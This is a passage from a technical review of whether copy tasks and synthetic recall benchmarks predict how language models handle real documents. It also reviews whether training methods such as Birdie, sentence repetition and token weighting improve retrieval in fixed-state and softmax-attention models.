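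Defenders can also argue that LRA measures how easily a design learns from few labelled examples. S4 reached its scores without the extra training that transformers needed, which is an advantage when data are scarce. Miralles-González and colleagues accept that such differences exist, but want researchers to measure them separately from long-range ability.

Researchers still use the benchmark widely in 2026, mostly to check that a cheaper or modified model hasn't lost accuracy. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) uses all six tasks to test a method for removing parts of a state-space model's state, and *LapMerge* (2026) uses the shorter ones to test a method that merges tokens until only 10% remain. Some papers now interpret the scores more carefully. *FLARE++* (2026) acknowledges the tasks' bias towards position and locality, and uses LRA only to check that a model built for physics equations also works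 on other data. But *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) still presents it as a standard test of long-range ability.

Most of these papers leave out Path-X, the task that is hardest to solve with local information and takes the most compute. *Flexformer* (2026) and *Naju* use the other five tasks. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026) reports only Text and ListOps, and tests retrieval separately by hiding a fact in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

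## Do scores on copy tasks predict how language models use real documents?

Scores on copy tasks are more likely to predict how language models use real documents than scores on Long Range Arena's text tasks, which are poor predictors of how models handle long documents. People often need exact details from a document. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and an assistant that fills in a form from a contract has to copy the names, dates and amounts exactly. Random strings also keep models from answering from general knowledge, whereas a model that names David Bowie as the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth* may have found the name in the document or learned it in training. Copying also relies on induction heads, which language models use on ordinary text too.

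The case against copy tasks is that real documents differ from the random strings these tasks use. English is partly predictable, so it takes less memory to store than a random string of the same length. Most words in a text depend only on the few words before them. People who ask about a document seldom repeat its wording, so a copying mechanism usually has nothing to match.

In experiments on trained language models, copy scores predict performance fairly well on tasks that resemble looking up an entry in a form, but much less well on question answering.

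### Pythia and Mamba

Jelassi and colleagues compared two families of pretrained language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and used the same tokens. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at the same size, so it was the better language model by the usual measure.

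In the copying test, each model was given a passage of web text twice, followed by the passage's first word, and had to write the passage a third time. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words in each passage leaves the same words to remember but removes the grammar and sense that help a model guess the next one. Both families did worse on the shuffled passages, and Mamba's scores dropped more. Even the largest Mamba never copied a shuffled string of 300 tokens correctly. So predictable text makes copying easier for a model with a fixed state, as the critics say, but it didn't come close to removing Mamba's disadvantage.

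Jelassi and colleagues call copying "not a particularly realistic task". They also tested the models on the phone books, where the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba once the lists were long, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. For SQuAD, each model read a paragraph, one worked example and a question. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but on longer ones Mamba's score dropped while Pythia's stayed roughly level.

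The copy scores would lead one to expect this drop, but the evidence is thin. Jelassi and colleagues had only 50 questions for each paragraph length, so chance alone could easily move a score by seven points. They also left out the smaller models, which could not answer the questions reliably. These included a Pythia with 410 million parameters, which copies text and looks up phone numbers better than a Mamba nearly seven times its size. Copy scores can therefore be a fair guide to how well two models answer questions about a text when the models have the same size and training, but a very bad one otherwise.

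### Why average scores hide poor recall

Mamba predicted text better than Pythia but copied it much worse. Lindqvist and Orvieto showed in November 2026 how this can happen. They trained five models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. One model used softmax attention and the other four used different kinds of linear attention, but the rest of the network was the same. They then searched 16 million tokens of unseen text for places where recall should help.

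A token counted as a recall case if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text and was rare elsewhere, with at most 1,250 occurrences in 10 billion tokens. For example, if a match report has already mentioned the kicker Shaun Suisham, the surname after the next "Shaun" is easy to recall but hard to guess otherwise. Only 1.7% of the tokens were recall cases.

On those tokens, the fixed-state models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention. On all other tokens, their loss ranged from 0.02 nats lower to 0.04 nats higher. Kimi Delta Attention had the smallest recall deficit, 0.12 nats, and its loss was 0.02 nats lower than softmax attention's on the other 98.3% of tokens. Because the recall tokens were only 1.7% of the total, the deficit added 0.002 nats to its average loss, which was still about 0.018 nats lower than softmax attention's. Kimi Delta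 Attention would therefore have had the better perplexity, and perplexity alone would not have revealed the deficit.

The deficit also depends on how far back the earlier mention is and on whether the same token leads into both mentions. When the rare pair had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, the gap widened to 0.33 nats for Kimi Delta Attention and 0.46 for DeltaNet. Lindqvist and Orvieto also tracked rare single tokens from their first mention to their second. At distances of 512 tokens or more, the fixed-state models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse than softmax attention if the same token came just before both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse if a different token came before the second. A gap of 0.85 nats means that softmax attention gave the right token about 2.3 times the probability. The fixed-state models were weakest at finding a distant passage by the words that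 led into it, which copy tasks require.

Recall cases with a distance of 512 tokens or more are rare, at least in this kind of text, where they made up about three tokens in a thousand. The share of recall cases varies with the source. *Zoology* had earlier reported 6.4% in the Pile, and Lindqvist and Orvieto got 4.3% when they repeated the count on part of the Pile with a tokenizer like *Zoology*'s. The Pile includes program code, court opinions and scientific papers, which repeat names and phrases more than ordinary web pages do.

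In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model needs to predict the next token. They sampled positions 6,000 to 7,000 tokens into government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and kept those where a model of seven or eight billion parameters predicted the next token correctly and confidently. Then they hid all but the last few dozen tokens and lengthened the visible part until the model was right and confident again. For 75 to 80% of the positions, the last 96 tokens were enough.

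This figure probably overstates how much language depends on nearby text, because the sample excludes tokens the model got wrong by missing a distant clue. When Vakilian and colleagues required all of the model's probabilities to stay nearly the same, not just its top choice, more positions needed a long stretch of text. But their main conclusion agrees with the recall count, and both support Blouir and colleagues' suspicion that next-token training does little to teach long-range retrieval.

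Distant recall can still be important, because how often a token occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. A tenant, for example, may need only one figure from a 50-page lease.

### Asking in the document's own words

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested the same models on six document benchmarks. In four, the model answers questions about a supporting text. In the other two, SWDE and FDA, it extracts attributes from web pages and from documents on medical devices. The original prompts included "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was", which the model had to complete. In a second version, they replaced each prompt with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, in this case "Goblin King (played by". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

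| Benchmark | Length in tokens | Softmax, original prompt | Kimi Delta, original prompt | Softmax, document's words | Kimi Delta, document's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
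| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

With the original prompts, the two models averaged 29.3% and 30.2% on the four question sets. That 0.9-point difference is too small to mean anything, because Allen-Zhu reports in *Physics of Language Models* that at about this scale, a new random initialization or a reshuffling of the training data can change accuracy by two to four points. When prompted with the document's own words, the model with softmax attention scored 68.7% and the other scored 52.6%.

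On the two extraction benchmarks, the model that was worse at copying was already much worse with the original prompts, scoring 21.0% against 52.1%. Those prompts end with a label that the document itself uses, such as "director:" or "Measurand:". Real requests for a field in a form, an invoice or a product page usually repeat the document's wording too.

Length probably explains part of the pattern. The three question sets on which Kimi Delta Attention kept up have texts of about 300 tokens. On Natural Questions, where texts are six times as long, it fell behind even with the original prompts, and by 30 points when the prompts used the document's words. The benchmarks with matching labels are also among those with long documents, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of wording from that of distance.

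Among models from the same experiment, copy scores predicted performance on some tasks better than on others. In a direct copying test after ordinary training, softmax attention copied 2,048-token passages with 95.4% of tokens correct under teacher forcing. DeltaNet got 56%, not much more than the roughly half it could guess without seeing the passage. DeltaNet was also 37 points behind softmax attention on extraction, but only three points behind on the question sets with original prompts (26.4% against 29.3%).

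To find out whether the models were reading the documents or answering from prior knowledge, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer wherever it occurred in the text, changing "David Bowie" to "Syrup Check", for example. On TriviaQA, with the original prompt, the models gave the replacement 16.4% of the time with softmax attention and 14.4% with Kimi Delta Attention. With the document's four words, the rates were 73.8% and 60.3%.

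With the original prompt, the models also gave the original answer 13.4% and 14.6% of the time, although that answer no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Without the document, Kimi Delta Attention still answered 15.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.7% when it had the document. So perhaps a third of its ordinary score came from what it already knew. This supports the argument for testing with random strings, which a model can't already know.

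The replacement test can make sensible behaviour look like a failure to read. A model might find "Syrup Check" but reject it as an unlikely name for a singer. The medical-device documents partly avoid this problem because their entries are hard to guess anyway. On these documents, softmax attention scored 52.7% with the true entries, 52.0% with the invented ones, and zero without the document. That benchmark works much like a lookup test with random strings, even though its documents are real.

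### The numbers and names a fixed state loses

Text is easier to store than random strings because many of its words are predictable, but the words people look up in documents often aren't. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, the December 2025 study that rebuilt texts from Mamba's state, measured how much of each kind of word was lost. In 256-token news texts, the smallest Mamba (130 million parameters) lost 50.8% of the numbers and 35.8% of the tokens in names of organisations. The 1.4-billion-parameter model lost 22.7% and 12.3%. Numbers were the worst-preserved part of speech at both sizes.

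The rebuilt numbers were often far off. On the news text, the 130-million model's errors averaged 8.4 times the true value. Sequences made entirely of random numbers were nearly impossible to rebuild. At 256 tokens, their overlap with the originals was 0.5 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for ordinary text.

Rarity in training is a likely cause. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", appeared about 16,000 times. Models also left more gaps in passages that were harder to predict.

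These results weaken the objection that text is compressible. A model can use the context to restore a missing "the" but not a missing invoice total. In this respect, the figures in a document are more like the random strings of a copy task than like the document's sentences. However, the study did not test question answering. The network that rebuilt the texts may also have made some of the errors, so the losses in Mamba's state could be smaller than these percentages.

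### Do synthetic and realistic tests rank models alike?

For long inputs, developers of language models use the needle-in-a-haystack test, a close relative of the copy task, and rarely report plain copying. In the needle test, a model must retrieve a short statement hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text. RULER, a larger suite, has thirteen synthetic tasks, eight of them versions of the needle test.

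Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) checked in *HELMET* whether copy tasks rank models in the same order as realistic tasks do. Their benchmark has seven categories, including questions about whole novels, summaries, answers with citations, and questions to answer from retrieved passages. They computed rank correlations between tests across 35 instruction-tuned models, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The original needle test had a correlation of 0.8 or lower with every realistic category.

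Some of their results at 128,000 tokens show why.

| Model | Original needle test | Questions on long documents | Answers with citations | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100 | 59.3 | 44.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 59.6 | 43.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 100 | 56.3 | 7.5 | 49.7 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (hybrid) | 100 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 46.9 |
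| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 46.5 |

Four of these models have perfect scores on the needle test but very different results on the other tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly failed the needle test but was almost the best model overall. Yen and colleagues found that most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the original test, so it is of little use for ranking them. Harder versions, such as one that surrounds the target with similar needles, were more useful. Scores on answering questions from retrieved passages best predicted scores on the other realistic tasks. All of those passages were relevant to the question, but most did not contain the answer.

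Some of the 0.8 correlation arises because the 35 models differ in overall quality. Those that can't use a 128,000-token input at all will do badly on every test, whatever it measures. "Poor predictor" may therefore be a fair description, even though a correlation of 0.8 would count as strong in many fields.

In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted labelled questions in long documents and asked models to find and answer particular ones. Across 11 open models, rankings on this harder needle-in-a-haystack test correlated at 0.95 with average rankings on three benchmarks of long real documents. The correlation was 0.94 when the labels were deliberately confusing, but only 0.17 for OOlong-synth, an existing synthetic test in which models must combine information from across a text.

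Saturation accounts for some of the difference between the two studies. Scores on Xiao and colleagues' needle test ranged from about 5% to 74%, so the test could separate the models. General ability may account for much of the rest. All five of their synthetic tests, including those for logic and arithmetic, ranked the same model first and the same model last. If a stronger model does better on everything, scores on a recall test will correlate with scores on a document benchmark even if the benchmark requires little recall. The correlation also comes from a small group of models, most of them from the Qwen family or built on it. The correlation is good evidence that a hard recall test can rank models for use on documents, but weak evidence that recall is the reason.

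Later work has confirmed that a near-perfect score on an easy test no longer distinguishes one good model from another. *CoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to rotary position encoding, compared several methods for extending a model's input length. All of them were nearly perfect on two of RULER's needle tasks between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, although they differed clearly on real documents. On another synthetic task, finding numbers in long lists, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Hybrid models now pass the simple needle test too. The one in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), which compresses distant text, retrieves single needles almost without error up to 128,000 tokens.

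A model's scores on two needle tests can differ widely. *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (Huang, 2024) compared a Mamba-2, a transformer and a hybrid, each with 2.7 billion parameters and the same training data. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, Mamba-2 found a number hidden among repeated sentences 57 to 80% of the time, depending on the number's position, but never found one hidden in essays. The transformer failed with both fillers, and the hybrid found the number in essays 26 to 59% of the time. Repeated filler is easy for a gate to ignore, as in selective copying, so Mamba-2's success with it did not show that the model could find a number in prose.

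Some newer needle tests also make it harder to find the answer by matching words. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that the questions in the needle-style benchmarks it uses often share no clear wording with the passage that answers them. This makes such tests more like real questions and less like copying.

### Frontier models and the limits of recall

Xiao and colleagues also tested larger models, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. One of their tests, MRCR, is close to a copy task. The model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and must reproduce one earlier reply, such as the second of several poems on the same subject. In LongBench-v2 and Loong, the model answers questions about long real documents, including financial reports and legal cases. In BrowseComp Long Context, it must answer hard questions using a large collection of web pages.

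| Model | MRCR | LongBench-v2 | Loong | BrowseComp Long Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.3 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 88.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.8 | 49.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 44.6 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion | 31.9 | 43.9 | 38.2 | 64.2 |
| QwenLong-L1, 32 billion | 27.7 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 69.9 |

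The six models rank in nearly the same order on MRCR as on LongBench-v2 and Loong. On BrowseComp Long Context, the same model comes first, but the two models worst at reproducing earlier replies in MRCR did better than three much larger ones. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, but the results are consistent with the idea that a copying score tracks general strength on many document tasks and misses what makes a model good at a particular one.

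Failures on copy tasks can be just as hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, among other models, makes position errors in repetitive strings, yet its predecessor has the best score in every column of this table. Long stretches of two repeating symbols are uncommon in reports and legal cases, so a model can copy them incorrectly and still work very well with documents.

Good recall does not guarantee a good answer either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test of five open and closed models on mathematics, question answering and programming. The researchers put the necessary evidence at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and the question at the end, with distracting text in between. Every model did substantially worse as the distracting text grew, even when it could reproduce all the evidence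 word for word, so a copy task would not have detected the decline.

Doubling the length of a string doubles what a model must remember to copy it, but questions about longer documents don't necessarily require remembering more. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed 6,550 questions from 17 long-context tasks and found that longer inputs went with slightly less evidence per question (a correlation of −0.24) and evidence that was slightly less scattered (−0.18). The number of reasoning steps had almost no relation to length (−0.01). A model that copies 10,000 tokens perfectly has shown that it can store far more than most questions about a 10,000-token text require.

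Allen-Zhu would leave copying and associative recall out of architecture comparisons because small, shallow networks can solve them. He prefers synthetic tasks that need several steps, such as following a chain of links through a list to find the item eight links ahead. On these tasks, transformers with full attention could follow about twice as many steps as linear models. He attributes the gap to compression and retrieval errors that accumulate with each step, not to a lack of memory capacity.

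That explanation gives recall a larger role in reasoning than his dismissal of copy tasks suggests. If a model retrieves the right item 95% of the time and each step depends on the one before, it will complete a four-step chain only about 81% of the time. Two models that score almost the same on a single lookup can therefore score very differently on a question that needs several. In Allen-Zhu's experiments with real text, the linear models also trailed full transformers on retrieval-heavy tasks, and every model, including the transformers, failed the simplest two-step questions.

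## Does training a model to copy improve its retrieval and question answering?

Training a model to copy improves its retrieval, most reliably when the request repeats words from the document. When a question uses different words from the text, copy training alone has made little difference. The evidence comes mainly from two projects. In 2024, Blouir and colleagues mixed copying exercises throughout a model's training, and in November 2026 Lindqvist and Orvieto added repeated text near the end of training. Both projects also changed other things, and those changes account for much of the gain on question answering.

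### Birdie's mixture of exercises

Blouir and colleagues call their procedure Birdie. It replaces plain next-token training with several exercises made from the same text. For the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine", they look like this:

| Exercise | What the model reads | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The ferry leaves | at nine |
| Copying | The ferry leaves at nine | The ferry leaves at nine |
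| Selective copying (their version) | The sentence, with the markers "ferry" and "nine" | leaves at |
| Infilling | The ___ leaves at ___ | ferry, nine |
| Deshuffling | nine leaves The at ferry | The ferry leaves at nine |
| Autoencoding | The ___ leaves at ___ | The ferry leaves at nine |

The researchers had trouble setting the proportions by hand because the best mixture seemed to change during training and to differ between designs. They therefore trained a small second network, the reward model, to predict how much each mixture would reduce the main model's errors. For most of training, the reward model scores 2,048 random mixtures every 1,000 steps, and the main model then trains on the average of the best eight. The reward for cutting the loss from 4.5 to 4.2 is about the same as for cutting it from 0.6 to 0.52, which keeps training from concentrating on exercises the main model already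 does well.

Birdie also splits the state in half of the layers, so that one part processes the prompt forwards as usual and the other processes it backwards from the last token. The backward part switches off where the answer begins, since it would otherwise leak the answer during training. The total state size stays the same.

The main experiments used three models, each with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens. One was Hawk, a recurrent model that carries 2,560 numbers in each of its 20 layers. The others were a simpler gated state-space model and a transformer.

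### Phone books, paragraphs and stories

The phone books had 750 to 800 entries, or about 16,000 tokens, and the models had to return between one and 32 numbers at once. Because the models had trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens, each first trained for 1,000 more steps on phone books. After ordinary training, Hawk did poorly even when asked for a single number, and a wide search for better training settings didn't help. After Birdie, it found a single number without error in all 1,024 test books. Its accuracy fell as it had to return more numbers, up to 32, whereas the transformers did well throughout.

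Looking up a phone number is similar to selective copying, but the models still needed training on phone books to do it. Hawk could learn the task after training with Birdie, but not after ordinary training.

The test also requires less memory than the size of the book suggests. In the sample prompt that Blouir and colleagues print, the names appear both before and after the book, so a model can store only the numbers it needs. Thirty-two ten-digit numbers take about 1,060 bits to store, while all the numbers in an 800-entry book take about 26,600.

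The other tests used models that had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Test | Hawk, ordinary training | Hawk, Birdie without backward reading | Hawk, full Birdie | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, full Birdie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) | 16.6 | 27.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 76.1 |
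| Filling a gap in a story | 33.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Average of 21 general tests | 39.6 | 40.8 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 39.7 |

On SQuAD, the full procedure more than tripled Hawk's score. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in an output of up to 128 tokens, so a model could score by copying a long stretch of the paragraph without understanding the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hawk's F1 score, which gives partial credit for matching words and penalises extra ones, also rose from 10.0 to 22.4.

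Hawk with Birdie was still eight points behind the ordinary transformer and 20 behind the transformer that had the same training, so Blouir and colleagues are generous in describing the result as comparable to transformers. But the gap between the two designs was 47 points before Birdie, so the training helped the recurrent model more than the transformer.

In the story test, the model reads a sequence of three to seven events with one missing and picks the missing event from four options. In one example, a stranger hands Ellie a letter, and two lines later she is nearing an island with a map that feels warm. The prompt contains no passage that the model could copy to get the answer. The infilling exercise is much closer to this task than copying is, so it probably accounts for most of Hawk's nine-point gain.

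The general tests are meant to show that the exercises did no harm elsewhere, and the average scores hardly changed. But some of the tests were too hard for these models to reveal harm. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, every version of Hawk scored between 22% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### How much of the gain comes from copying?

No experiment removed only the copying exercises from Birdie, so Hawk's score without them is unknown. Hawk may not have done much plain copying. Blouir and colleagues found that autoencoding, in which the model rebuilds a text from a version with gaps, improved copying so much that they could cut the share of copying exercises almost to zero.

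The most informative comparisons come from the simpler state-space model. Its SQuAD scores, on the same measure, were:

| Training of the simpler model | SQuAD score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 14.7 |
| Birdie without backward reading | 15.0 |
| All the exercises in fixed proportions | 18.5 |
| UL2 (an older mixture of infilling and continuation) | 18.6 |
| Full Birdie | 31.3 |

The fixed mixture also contained copying and selective copying, yet it did no better than UL2, which contained neither, and it didn't help with the phone books either. Including copying exercises in a model's training is therefore not enough. Blouir and colleagues take the result as evidence that the changing proportions matter. Another possible reason is that they chose the fixed proportions using much smaller models and general tests that require little retrieval, so the mixture may have been a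 bad one for retrieval.

Without backward reading, the exercises barely improved the simpler model's score on SQuAD. They added about 11 points to Hawk's score, and backward reading added the rest of its 39-point gain. Based on Birdie's results, copying can be credited with at most those 11 points, and that credit is shared with Hawk's other exercises.

The procedure is also hard to add to an existing model. Early attempts to apply it to 1.4-billion-parameter models as a second stage of training failed.

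### Reading the document with the question in mind

Backward reading probably helps because the SQuAD prompts put the paragraph first and the question last. A layer that reads backward processes the question first, as in the key-first task, where Jelassi and colleagues found that fixed-state models do well. It can then pick out the relevant part of the paragraph, which the next layer can carry forward to the answer.

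Hawk's results fit this explanation. Backward reading made a large difference on SQuAD but little on the phone books, where the sample prompt already puts the names first.

*Just read twice* (2024), which shares several authors with *Zoology*, had pursued a similar idea. One of its methods is to repeat the prompt, so that a fixed-state model reads the document again after seeing the question. This requires no training and doesn't enlarge the model's state, so any gain must come from better use of the memory the model already has. Doubling the prompt adds less computation for a fixed-state model than for one with softmax attention, because a fixed-state model's computation per token doesn't grow with length.

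The same project trained linear-attention models to read the prompt in both directions, with separate weights for the prompt and the answer. It trained them on a fixed mixture of two tasks, continuing a text and filling in masked words. Blouir and colleagues doubt that such a mixture is enough to make a fixed-state model good at retrieval, because a similar mixture, UL2, did not work for their own model.

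### Copying alone and what it costs

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a language model on copying alone, which Birdie did not do. They started with a pretrained DeltaNet model of about 340 million parameters and trained it to reproduce web text passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Before the copy training, having the original passage in its input barely helped the model copy 4,096 tokens. Afterwards, it predicted 99.8% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing.

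The model could also copy passages longer than those it had trained on, though its accuracy declined gradually to 62% at 16,384 tokens. A second round of training on longer passages raised that to 98%, with 77% at 32,768 tokens. A softmax model that received the first round of copy training was perfect up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3% at 8,192, probably because its rotary position encoding had not covered such distances in training. At 99.8% accuracy per token, a 4,096-token copy would still contain about eight errors, so a flawless copy would be rare.

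Copy training reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.4% to 22.4% when there was no original passage to copy. One-layer models with an eighth of its width or less, trained on ordinary text, scored 21.4% and 25.7% on a similar measure. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, since a model trained to copy may keep searching for an original when there is none. But the training also included no ordinary prediction, so nothing in it maintained that ability.

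Lindqvist and Orvieto did not test this model on questions about documents. It can store a passage of thousands of words almost exactly, which shows that its state had unused capacity, but answering questions also requires the knowledge of language that the copy training damaged.

### Repeating one sentence in ten

Their milder method keeps ordinary next-token training but changes the text. It copies passages of whole sentences, averaging 64 tokens per passage, and inserts them at later sentence boundaries in the same input. When the model reaches a copy, it can predict the words by finding the original. With about 10% of the tokens copied, recall cases (tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the text) rose from 1.7% to 2.9% of the total.

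They applied the method only during the last 20% of training, keeping the number of tokens and steps the same. Appending a complete copy of the text brought smaller gains for about the same amount of computation. In tests on smaller models, passages of 8 to 32 tokens worked less well than the longer ones. With Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of their four linear-attention designs, raising the repetition rate to 58% gave worse question-answering scores than no repetition.

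### Extra weight for tokens that need distant context

Their other method leaves the text alone and makes some tokens count for more in training. To find those tokens, the model reads each text twice. In one reading it has the whole text, and in the other it has only the current stretch of at most 512 tokens, with its memory reset at the start of each stretch. For each token $y_i$, the method compares the logarithms of the two probabilities that the model gave to the correct token:

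$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{full}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{short}}(y_i)$$

The weight of the token is then

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \min(e^{\Delta_i},\, 5) & \text{if } \Delta_i > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{\Delta_i}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the weight measures how many times more probable the token became once the model could see the whole text. Suppose a contract names the landlord as Okafor, and the name appears again 900 tokens later. If the model gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.30 with the whole text and 0.10 with the short stretch, the ratio is 3, and the token counts three times. If the probability with the short stretch is 0.15, the ratio is 2, which is below the threshold of $e$ (about 2.72), so the token counts once. If it is 0.01, the ratio is 30, and the cap reduces the weight to 5. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context before them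 always count once.

If $\ell_i$ is the model's ordinary loss on token $i$ when it has the whole text, the training loss over $n$ tokens is the weighted average

$$\frac{w_1 \ell_1 + w_2 \ell_2 + \dots + w_n \ell_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the average weight at 1, so giving some tokens more weight slightly reduces the weight of the others. If two tokens in a hundred have a weight of 4 and the other 98 have a weight of 1, each of those 98 counts for about 0.94 after the division.

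Lindqvist and Orvieto added the threshold to an earlier method, LongCE, which also adjusts the weights of tokens that benefit only slightly. Kimi Delta Attention's loss on unseen text rose by 0.087 nats without the threshold and 0.033 with it, while the gains on documents were about the same.

The formula gives a token extra weight only if the model has begun to use distant text to predict it. If the model has not yet learned to use the first "Okafor", both readings give the same probability and the token gets no extra weight. Repeated sentences help because they create many easy places for the model to start using distant text.

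### Which gains carried over to documents?

The next table gives accuracy on the two extraction benchmarks and the four question sets, all run with their original prompts. The fixed-state columns show averages over the four linear-attention designs.

| Training | Extraction, fixed-state | Extraction, softmax | Questions, fixed-state | Questions, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.7 | 52.1 | 27.9 | 29.3 |
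| Repeated sentences | 26.6 | 58.2 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| Extra weight | 23.6 | 60.7 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Both | 34.2 | 65.4 | 33.1 | 36.1 |

Together, the two methods raised the fixed-state models' scores by 18.5 points on extraction and 5.2 on question answering. But they also raised the models' average perplexity on two standard text datasets by 2.0, from about 30 to 32.

The repeated sentences, which come closest to copy training, raised extraction by 10.9 points and question answering by 0.7. Softmax attention lost a point on question answering. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes in question answering could easily be chance. A model that has learned to find an earlier occurrence of its latest words can match the label at the end of an extraction prompt to the document, but most question prompts give it little to match. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used prompts with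 the document's own words, sentence repetition raised Kimi Delta Attention's average over all six benchmarks by 15 points, which supports this explanation.

Their measurements on ordinary text show the same limit more directly. On rare tokens whose second mention came at least 512 tokens after the first, repetition training reduced the fixed-state models' loss by 0.18 to 0.30 nats when the same token came immediately before both mentions. When the preceding tokens differed, their loss rose by 0.04 to 0.07 nats. The extra weighting reduced the loss in both cases, by 0.57 to 0.74 nats. It can reward the use of distant context whether or not the wording matches, which may be why it improved question answering.

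Another variant gave every recall case five times the weight, whether or not distant context helped the model there. With Kimi Delta Attention, it added only 1.6 points on question answering and 2.6 on extraction, compared with 5.0 and 8.5 for the threshold method. Training aimed at repeated word pairs made the model better at predicting those pairs, but improved its work with documents less than the threshold method did.

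How well a model copies can also depend on where in the text the copying happens. In a test with a model of about 60 million parameters and 20% repetition, accuracy at copying random spans from 512 tokens back rose from 18% to 45% near the 1,024th token, but only from 10% to 18% near the 4,080th. Accuracy at the later position was 31% when both copies started and ended at sentence boundaries, as they did in training.

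Lindqvist and Orvieto report that, on recall cases at least 512 tokens back, their combined training brought fixed-state models level with softmax attention that had ordinary training. When softmax attention received the same combined training, it also improved and stayed ahead of every fixed-state model. The table shows the same pattern, with the gap between the designs narrowing from 36 points to 31 on extraction and widening from about one point to three on questions. Better training therefore helps fixed-state models use memory they had left unused, but it does much the same for transformers.

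The methods helped more when used throughout training than when added only at the end. With both methods throughout, Kimi Delta Attention scored 48.9% on extraction, compared with 39.1% with the late start, and 36.2% on question answering, compared with 35.1%. Perplexity rose by about the same amount either way. In the smaller models, using repetition from the first step more than doubled the gain on prompts in the document's words, again with the same rise in perplexity. A developer who wants these gains would do better to start early than to wait until the model is finished.

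### Uneven results on hidden needles

The gains were much less consistent when the models had to find a number, code or pair of words hidden in a long text, and they could depend heavily on the prompt's wording. For two-word answers in texts of about 4,000 tokens, repetition training raised Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 17% to 75% when the prompt repeated the exact words before the answer, but only from 1% to 2% with the standard prompt.

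On a task with numbers hidden in essays of the same length, repetition made three of the four designs worse with the standard prompt:

| Design | Ordinary training | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | 55% | 58% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 48% | 21% |
| DeltaNet | 24% | 11% |
| Gated linear attention | 30% | 7% |

With both methods, Gated DeltaNet fell from 72% to 4% when a colon was added to the end of the prompt, but rose from 62% to 88% when the prompt used the exact words from the text. The model could still find the number, though whether it did depended on a small change in the prompt.

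Length doesn't explain these failures. On the same task, the Kimi Delta Attention model that had both methods throughout training scored 99% on complete answers at about 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. Its accuracy on single answer tokens under teacher forcing varied far less, at 100%, 95% and 100%.

Averaged over lengths and the four single-needle tasks, this model's rate of complete answers rose from 37.2% to 54.4% with the standard prompt, and from 53.1% to 83.8% with the exact words. These averages hide some complete failures, so someone choosing a model for real documents would need to test it with the kind of prompts its users write.

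### Starting from a used state

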